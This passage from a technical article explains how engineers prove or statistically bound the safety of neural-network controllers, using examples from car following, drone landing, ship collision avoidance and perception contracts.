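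Each calculation makes the set slightly too large, and the excess grows from step to step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of these methods. Four verifiers attempted 12 problems, whose networks had at most about 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

In one problem, a car follows another at about 30 metres per second with an initial gap of 79 to 100 metres. The car ahead suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the network must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the initial speed. All four verifiers proved this in under four seconds, although one used a slightly different model in which the network updates its command continuously. The proofs assume the network receives the exact distance, so they do not cover a camera that misjudges it.

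A drone with 12 state variables was harder to verify. It had to reach and stay within a 12-centimetre height band. One verifier proved this in 33 seconds and another took almost an hour. A third could prove it only for ranges of starting positions and speeds 100 times narrower. No verifier fully solved a spacecraft-docking problem, even though simulated runs of the problem looked safe. The overall results were essentially unchanged from 2025.

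How engineers train a network can matter more than which verifier they use. In a navigation problem, the verifier CORA took 412 seconds to prove that a robot with an ordinary network would avoid an obstacle and reach its goal. It took 2.3 seconds for a network of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The competition also includes a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The pilot may respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. The verifiers simplified this by assuming either that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or that the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The aircraft had to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

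| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |

The aircraft in these violations are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so the violations are not yet near collisions. But they show that the result for the same networks depends on the proof's assumptions about the pilot.

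### Ships restricted to permitted manoeuvres

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove something about the software around it. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, did this for a simulated container ship that must follow COLREGs. They translated the collision-avoidance rules into temporal logic, which is also used for the runtime monitors described earlier. One rule requires a ship that has to give way to make a clearly visible turn, which they define as at least 20 degrees.

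At each decision, the software works out which rule applies and which actions the network may choose from.

1. If no rule applies, every normal combination of acceleration and turning rate is allowed.
2. If the other ship has to give way, the only allowed action is to keep course and speed.
3. If the network's own ship has to give way, the software searches for turns in the correct direction that keep the ships apart and take them off their collision course. It allows only those.
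4. If the other ship could reach the path of the network's ship within three minutes by any manoeuvre in an assumed range, an emergency controller takes over.

The proof shows that this filter permits only actions that comply with the formalised rules. The proof would hold for any network, however badly trained, because the network can't select a forbidden action. The filter also avoids the difficulty of verifying a large network, since it checks a limited number of manoeuvres while the ship is under way.

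Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 critical encounters, kept 600 of them for testing, and also used recorded ship traffic. The filtered network always followed the formalised rules and never collided. Even after training, networks without the filter often broke the rules and collided, including those rewarded for following the rules.

The absence of collisions is a test result, not part of the proof. COLREGs require a ship in an emergency to minimise the risk of collision but don't define how, so Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that their emergency manoeuvre does this. The proof also assumes open sea, exactly two ships, and perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and speed. With three ships, the rules can require one ship to hold its course for the second and turn for the third, and COLREGs don't specify how to resolve the conflict. Regulators have to decide what the ship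 should do in that case, so a more powerful verifier would not help.

### Proofs and statistical bounds compared

A formal proof and a statistical bound can both support the word "guarantee" in a safety case, but they cover different failures.

| | Formal proof | Statistical bound |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every input in the stated region | A random new trial from the sampled source, with a permitted failure rate |
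| Adversarial inputs | Covered if they lie in the region | Not covered, because an attacker does not choose at random |
| Rare failures | Ruled out within the region, however rare | Allowed up to the stated limit, about 3/n after n clean trials |
| Dependence on a model | Needs the network itself, and a model of the vehicle and its surroundings for claims about movement | Needs no equations, but the trials must represent the conditions of use |
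| What engineers can specify | Conditions they can write as formulas | Anything a person or program can label as a pass or failure, including a missed pedestrian |
| Larger networks | Can make a proof impossible in practice | Do not increase the number of trials for a holdout bound |

If a verifier reaches no result, engineers have no guarantee, even if the network is safe. A statistical test, however, always produces some limit, though it may be too high to be useful.

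### Should engineers aim for certainty or a low probability?

The main argument for proof is that sampling is likely to miss some failures. Suppose a fault causes a crash in one encounter in a billion. A test of 3 million encounters has only a 0.3% chance of revealing it, but a fleet with 10 billion encounters a year would crash about ten times a year. An attacker who discovers the fault may make these crashes more common by deliberately creating the conditions that cause them.

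One set of competition problems contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. A simple verifier that relies on such an attack found none in the 60 problems, whereas α,β-CROWN, which searches systematically, found 45. This result shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that a network has no faults. Because the faults were artificial, it doesn't show how common hidden faults are in real networks.

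In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue that proofs of deterministic safety will not scale to machines that operate in complex surroundings. Such a proof must show that the system never fails in any scenario the environment can produce. They propose probabilistic safety instead, which requires only that the probability of failure stays below a tolerated threshold. Engineers would prove an upper limit on this probability, improve the system, and then prove a smaller upper limit.

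They argue mainly that the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe them. Proofs then take too long, or need such cautious assumptions that they classify many safe states as dangerous. They add that, despite decades of progress, nobody to their knowledge has shown that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic.

No car can be deterministically safe in this sense. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop, so it will hit a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres ahead if it has no room to swerve. Supporters of formal methods therefore usually prove something weaker, such as compliance with traffic rules or safety under stated limits on how others move. The objection from He and colleagues applies less to these narrower claims, and the ACAS Xu and ship results show that some of them can be proved. The objection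 is much stronger for systems that rely on cameras, because engineers can't write down the region that a proof would have to cover.

Probabilistic safety has its own scaling problem, which He and colleagues call the curse of rarity. One threshold they mention is 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft. A fleet would have to fly about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence, by counting alone, that it meets this threshold. He and colleagues therefore propose combining direct statistical methods with models such as reachable sets, although these models bring back some of the assumptions about the environment that they criticise in formal proofs.

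## Combining a proof about control with a statistical bound on perception

The car-following proof in the previous section holds only if the network receives the exact distance to the car ahead, which a camera can't guarantee. Engineers can instead prove that the vehicle stays safe while its perception error is within a limit, and estimate from sampled trials how often the error exceeds that limit.

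### How much error a controller can tolerate

Suppose a drone must land within 2 metres of a marker on a ship's deck, and starts up to 10 metres to one side. Once a second, its camera estimates the offset from the marker, and the controller moves the drone by half the estimate. Wind and the ship's motion push the drone up to 0.3 metres off course between steps. If x is the true offset, v the camera's error and w the push, then

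x_next = x − ½(x + v) + w = ½x − ½v + w.

If the camera's error is never more than b metres, this gives

|x_next| ≤ ½|x| + ½b + 0.3.

Applying this inequality ten times gives a bound on the offset after ten seconds, when the drone touches down. The bound is 1.61 metres if b is 1 metre, and it stays below 2 metres for any b up to 1.39 metres. It holds for every starting point in the range and every sequence of errors and pushes within the limits.

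The calculation doesn't show how often the camera's error stays below 1.39 metres, which the team has to estimate from recorded landings. The risks then add up by the union bound:

P(violation) ≤ P(perception error exceeds its limit) + P(another assumption of the proof fails).

A correct proof adds no term of its own.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues call such a bound on perception error a perception contract. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (January 2024) compares it to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the reading is never wrong by more than 5 miles an hour can avoid speeding by keeping it at least 5 miles an hour below the speed limit. The enlarged boxes around chairs in *Perceive With Confidence* provide a similar margin.

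Early work on contracts covered a car keeping to a straight lane, a system with three state variables. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) analysed an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates, systems with 6 and 12 state variables. Its algorithm refines the contract using both recorded data and the safety requirement. It yields the states and surroundings in which the aircraft can land safely, and can also find conditions that may be unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon. A manufacturer could exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

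Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing these guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft in 2024. Boeing's simulations had shown better alignment with the runway, but the article gives no failure rates for either project.

Research on contracts has continued with a 2024 method that learns them from data and a 2025 method that combines them with Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at its target. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) cites both. Mitra, a co-author of all three papers, has helped to build an ultra-light research aircraft. Peper, Miao and colleagues plan to use their own method on camera-guided landing.

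### A separate error limit for each region

A single limit on the camera's error has to cover the worst conditions the camera meets. Suppose the drone's camera sees the marker at a steep angle from far away, so its error can reach 3 metres when the drone is more than 5 metres off but only 1 metre when it is closer. With a 3-metre limit everywhere, the calculation allows an offset of up to 3.61 metres at touchdown, and the proof fails. With a separate limit for each region, the largest possible offset falls to 4.4 metres after three steps. The 1-metre limit applies from then on, so the offset at touchdown is at most 1.62 metres.

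Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, automated this idea.

1. Record complete runs of the system with its final controller, including the true and estimated states.
2. Use some of the runs to divide the possible states into M regions.
3. For each region, score every remaining run by its largest perception error there, and calculate the conformal threshold for a miss rate of α/M.
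4. Give the regions and thresholds to a reachability tool, which calculates every state the system could reach if the errors stay within them.
5. Add the M miss rates. At least a share 1 − α of new runs then stay inside the calculated set, averaged over calibration sets.

As with other guarantees from sampled runs, the data must come from the controller the team wants to verify. The proof doesn't change the controller, so the data stay valid unless the proof fails and the team adjusts the controller.

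Using more regions separates large errors from small ones better, but each region then needs a stricter threshold. With 1,500 calibration runs, α = 0.05 and seven regions, each threshold is the 1,491st smallest score, so only nine runs may exceed it. Waite and colleagues therefore use a search algorithm to place the borders. It favours small limits in regions the system visits often and in those it visits early in a run, because early errors have more time to grow.

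#### Results for a simulated car on a hill

They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. One neural network estimated the car's position from an image, and another controlled the car. An earlier proof had shown that the controller reaches the top when it receives exact positions. The team added a type of blur that was not in the perception network's training images, which made the network's errors much larger at some positions than at others. The track is 1.8 units long, and the table shows the widest set of possible positions that the tool calculated at any of 90 time steps.

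| Limits on perception error | Widest set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole track | 0.939 | 18 minutes |
| Changing with time | 0.225 | 17 minutes |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 162 minutes |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 35 minutes |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 87 minutes |

With one limit for the whole track, the car could be almost anywhere on half of it. Using seven optimised regions, each with its own limit, made the set of possible positions about eight times narrower at the same 95% target. Computing time rose because a set that crosses a border between regions splits into branches, which the tool must follow separately. These figures are for starting positions in the middle fifth of the range used for calibration. The 95% is an average over the whole range, so coverage could be lower for that fifth alone.

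The advantage over time-varying limits depends on how well those limits are tuned. In the extended version, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, better tuning reduced the time-based method's widest set from 0.225 to 0.177. Using seven regions still gave a narrower widest set, 0.115, but took about five times as much computing time.

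The extension can also divide α unequally among regions. Giving a larger share to a region with a few very large errors lowers that region's threshold, but leaves less for the other regions. This made little difference for Mountain Car with seven regions, but usually helped slightly with fewer.

#### A racing car with a laser scanner

The second case study modelled a one-tenth-scale racing car turning a corner using a laser scanner. Its perception errors were largest near the corner. Using nine regions reduced the total area of the reachable sets over five seconds by only 0.5%, from 2.469 square metres with the best time-based limits to 2.456. The proved distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21 centimetres. In test runs, the errors stayed within the regional limits 97.5% of the time, so the union bound was still somewhat conservative.

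The proof for these five seconds took 212 hours to compute. The tool keeps the number of branches manageable by merging similar ones into a single larger set. Lowering the limit from 300 branches to 50 cut the time to 74 hours, and the tool could still prove a distance of 20 centimetres. With a limit of 25, the proof took 49 hours, but the tool could prove only 9 centimetres.

### Checking whether the model fits a new place

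A contract tested in one harbour may not hold in another, where the light and deck markings differ. Peper and colleagues calculate how strongly new data support reusing a proof in a new environment. Their method keeps the proved probability of safety but adjusts the confidence in it.

The method first divides the possible states into small tiles. For each tile, it records the network's estimates and uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound the probability of each estimate. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safety, 1 − β, that these intervals allow. With confidence 1 − α over the recorded data, the system is safe in the original environment with probability at least 1 − β.

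In the new environment, they record more estimates and use Bayesian inference to find which error probabilities are plausible there. The share of these plausible values that falls inside the old intervals is the confidence, 1 − γ, that the model still fits. They can then claim with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Unlike the confidence in a holdout bound, 1 − γ is a degree of belief about this environment.

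In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. From the usual starting point, the model checker proved a 69% chance of success. In four sets of 1,000 runs in an unchanged environment, the robot always succeeded, and confidence in the model was 65% to 78%. After the researchers shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more, the success rate was at most 50.5% and confidence fell to zero. They left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the model still applied, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles them.

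These confidence values are medians over all tiles, so half the tiles may have lower ones. The theorem needs the model to fit on every tile, and the confidence in that is much lower than the median. If ten tiles each fit with an independent probability of 70%, the chance that all ten fit is 2.8%, and the robot's world had 576 tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate, and it did separate unchanged environments from strongly shifted ones. The median is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it can't serve as the confidence in a safety guarantee.

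The proved probabilities also depend on the size of the tiles. Reducing their width from 1 unit to 0.75 raised the proved chance of success for the same robot from 4% to 70%. On Mountain Car, the method proved a 99.9% chance of reaching the top from two starting points, but in both the car started at or near full speed and only three or four steps from the goal.

### Proving a property of a surrogate

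These methods need a separate perception error and a model of the vehicle's motion. *QUANTIVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) needs neither, because it treats the whole driving system as a black box. It trains a small surrogate network to predict how close the car will come to other road users in a simulated scenario, and then verifies the surrogate.

1. Describe each scenario by a list of numbers θ, such as the other vehicle's speed, the fog density and the height of the sun.
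2. Run the driving system in sampled scenarios and record the smallest distance to another road user.
3. Train the surrogate f to predict this distance from θ.
4. Find λ, the largest difference between the predicted and simulated distances in a random sample drawn independently of the surrogate.
5. Use a verifier to prove that f(θ) − λ ≥ 0.2 metres for every θ in the range.

With enough samples in step 4, the surrogate is wrong by more than λ in at most 1% of new scenarios, with 99.9% confidence. The paper's formula requires 1,582 samples, although the exact condition needs only 688. If the verifier can't complete step 5, QuantiVA splits the range of the most influential parameter in two and repeats the procedure on each half.

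Li and colleagues applied this to Interfuser, a driving system that runs in the CARLA simulator, in nine test cases. The surrogate passed for the whole range in two of them, one with a car braking ahead and one with a pedestrian walking ahead. It passed for part of the range in the same two situations at other locations. One pedestrian crossing met only a weaker standard, which requires only that no sampled scenario contain a violation. In the other four cases, they found scenarios in which Interfuser came too close to someone.

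In one braking case, λ was at first 8.21 metres, so the surrogate would have had to predict a distance of at least 8.41 metres in every scenario. For scenarios with a higher sun, splitting the range reduced λ to 1.32 metres, and the proof succeeded.

The researchers also used unusually large values of λ to find faults that a collision test would count as safe driving. Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for a distant red light, or for one that did not exist. It also braked repeatedly after detecting the same stop line several times. Finding these faults required many simulations, which took an average of 390 hours, almost all the computing time.

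The proof about the surrogate doesn't lower the permitted failure rate. A violation can still occur wherever the surrogate is wrong by more than λ, which may happen in up to 1% of scenarios. A holdout test with 688 runs and no violations would give the same 1% limit at 99.9% confidence. The proof also shows where the predicted margin is small, but the scenarios with errors above λ could all be concentrated in one region.

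To check the results, Li and colleagues spent up to 14 days searching for violations with a genetic algorithm. In the pedestrian-ahead case that had passed over part of its range, they found six violations in 3,150 scenarios, all outside the part that passed. This agrees with the guarantee but can't confirm the 1% limit, because the search did not draw scenarios at random. The limit also applies only to the mix of fog, sunlight and speed that the team sampled, which may not match real roads.

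### A complete statement for the drone

Suppose the team fixes the drone's two error limits, 3 metres when it is far from the marker and 1 metre when it is near. It then records 299 new landings, using an independent positioning system to measure the true offsets. A landing counts as a breach if the camera's error exceeds its limit at any step or a push exceeds 0.3 metres. If there are no breaches, the team can state:

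*With 95% confidence, at least 99% of landings like those sampled end within 1.62 metres of the marker.*

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Proved | If the errors and pushes stay within their limits, the drone lands within 1.62 metres of the marker from any starting point up to 10 metres away |
| Estimated | With 95% confidence, the errors and pushes stay within their limits in at least 99% of landings |
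| Assumed | The test landings are i.i.d. draws from the conditions of use, the measured offsets are correct, the drone responds to commands as the equation says, and it starts within 10 metres |

Counting both kinds of breach together gives a stronger guarantee than testing for each separately. If separate tests had each shown, with 95% confidence, that camera errors and pushes breach their limits in at most 1% of landings, the combined guarantee would cover only 98% of landings with 90% confidence.

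### Is the guarantee only as strong as its sampled part?

The objection is correct about the size of the bound. If the proof's assumptions hold, every landing that misses the 2-metre zone includes a breach, but a breach need not cause a miss, so any set of test landings has at least as many breaches as misses. If the team records 1,049 landings with five breaches and no misses, counting breaches gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure probability, while counting misses gives 0.29% at the same confidence. Counting misses also doesn't require the equation for the drone's motion.

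A better proof can't compensate for a weak camera. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out that conventional software can be extremely reliable because engineers can specify what it should do. Learned components lack such specifications, and their failures are easy to find. They propose bounding each component's failure rate statistically, then calculating what those bounds imply for the whole system. Lowering the bound on the drone's breach rate to one in a million landings would take about 3 million landings without a breach, however good the proof is.

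The proof is more useful when conditions change on the control side. Suppose the test landings took place in calm water, where pushes rarely exceeded 0.1 metres, and the ship then moves to rougher water, where they are often close to 0.3 metres. The count of successful landings no longer applies because the drone has never landed in these conditions. The proof already covers those pushes, so the team only has to check that breaches have not become more common. They might have, because rough water may put spray on the lens and keep the drone for longer in the region where its camera is least accurate.
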